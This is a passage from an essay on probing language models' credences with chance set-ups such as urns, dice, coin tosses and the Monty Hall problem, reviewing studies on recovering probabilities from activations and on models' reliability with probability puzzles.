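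### Urns, dice and coins

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest labelling statements with their chance of being true instead of with "true" or "false". For example, a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, from which someone draws a ball at random. Researchers give the model the statement "The ball drawn is purple" and label it 0.4. They can generate as many such cases as they like, and train and test a probe on cases where the model should be uncertain, which is impossible with plain facts labelled true or false.

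The label relies on a widely accepted rule, the Principal Principle. *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* (2008) states it as the requirement to set one's subjective probability equal to the objective probability once one knows it. A probe that returns 0.4 may be reading a forecast, but it is not reading whether the ball is purple, because nothing in the prompt settles that. A reliable source who looks at the ball will say "purple" with probability 0.4, so the identity view also predicts 0.4.

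The simplest urns also allow a shortcut, because the prompt contains the numbers that make up the answer. *CogBench*, a set of psychological tasks for language models, uses a harder version. In an example that *CogBench* (2024) gives, a wheel selects urn F with probability 0.6 and urn J with probability 0.4. Urn F contains eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J two red and eight blue. After a red ball appears, the probability that it came from urn F is

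(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86,

a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. *CogBench* scores the number a model writes, but researchers could use the same problems to test a probe.

Some researchers have looked for chances in the activations. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, used 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5, along with the question about the opposite event in each case. They trained a network to compress the activations of Gemma-2-9B into ten numbers, in such a way that reversing the sign of the first number, z, turned the representation of one question into that of its opposite. They then converted z into a probability:

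P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Reversing the sign of z gives 1 − P, so the method builds in the rule that the two probabilities should add up to 1. It uses no information about the true chances.

On 480 new dice events, the model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.04 for the recovered probabilities. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate, and dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its total made them just as coherent as the recovered ones. The recovered and stated values had a correlation of 0.90. Zhu and colleagues took the activations from the final layer at the end of the question, just before the model produces its answer. The recovered probabilities could therefore be a more coherent version of the answer the model was about to give, which is a conditional text probability.

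They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the true chances, which is closer to the urn proposal. The probe fit the training questions almost perfectly, but on new dice its output correlated with the true chances at −0.13. This is a weak test of whether the model represents chance. Gemma-2-9B's activation vectors have 3,584 entries, and there were only 3,456 training questions including the opposites, so the probe could fit them without finding anything general. The questions also asked for a probability, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann proposed statements about the outcome, such as "The ball drawn is purple".

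Chance set-ups, such as coin tosses, can test both a model's credence and how firmly the model holds it. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both give heads a probability of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues measured the weight of a model's estimate in new tosses. After 64 tosses, an ideal observer's estimate has a weight of 64, whether the tosses appear as a sequence or as a summary of the counts. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight was between 20 and 53 for a sequence and between 9 and 151 for a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

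When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the same tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues argue that the models hold an answer but not the evidence for it, and work out the weight of that evidence each time by rereading the text. If so, a probe could recover the right probability from the activations but find only part of what a belief about the coin involves. This may not apply to facts a model learned in training, because there is no earlier text to reread.

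The labels for chance set-ups still match what the labellers believe, but anyone can check them by simulation. This is most useful for puzzles where intuition misleads people. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two-thirds of the time, but many people, including some mathematicians, have insisted that it makes no difference. Anyone who doubts the answer can run a program that plays the game 100,000 times and count the wins, rather than rely on an authority.

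Textbooks now give the right answer to that puzzle, so a model may have memorized it. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises but only 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Performance fell by over 20% when they disguised a problem's usual wording, and by up to 34% when they added misleading suggestions. Researchers could avoid memorized answers by inventing a new puzzle and finding its answer by simulation. The intuitive answer would then be a wrong one that the probe could follow instead. But a model that cannot solve the puzzle may have no correct credence for the probe to find, so researchers would need puzzles that the model can solve in some form.
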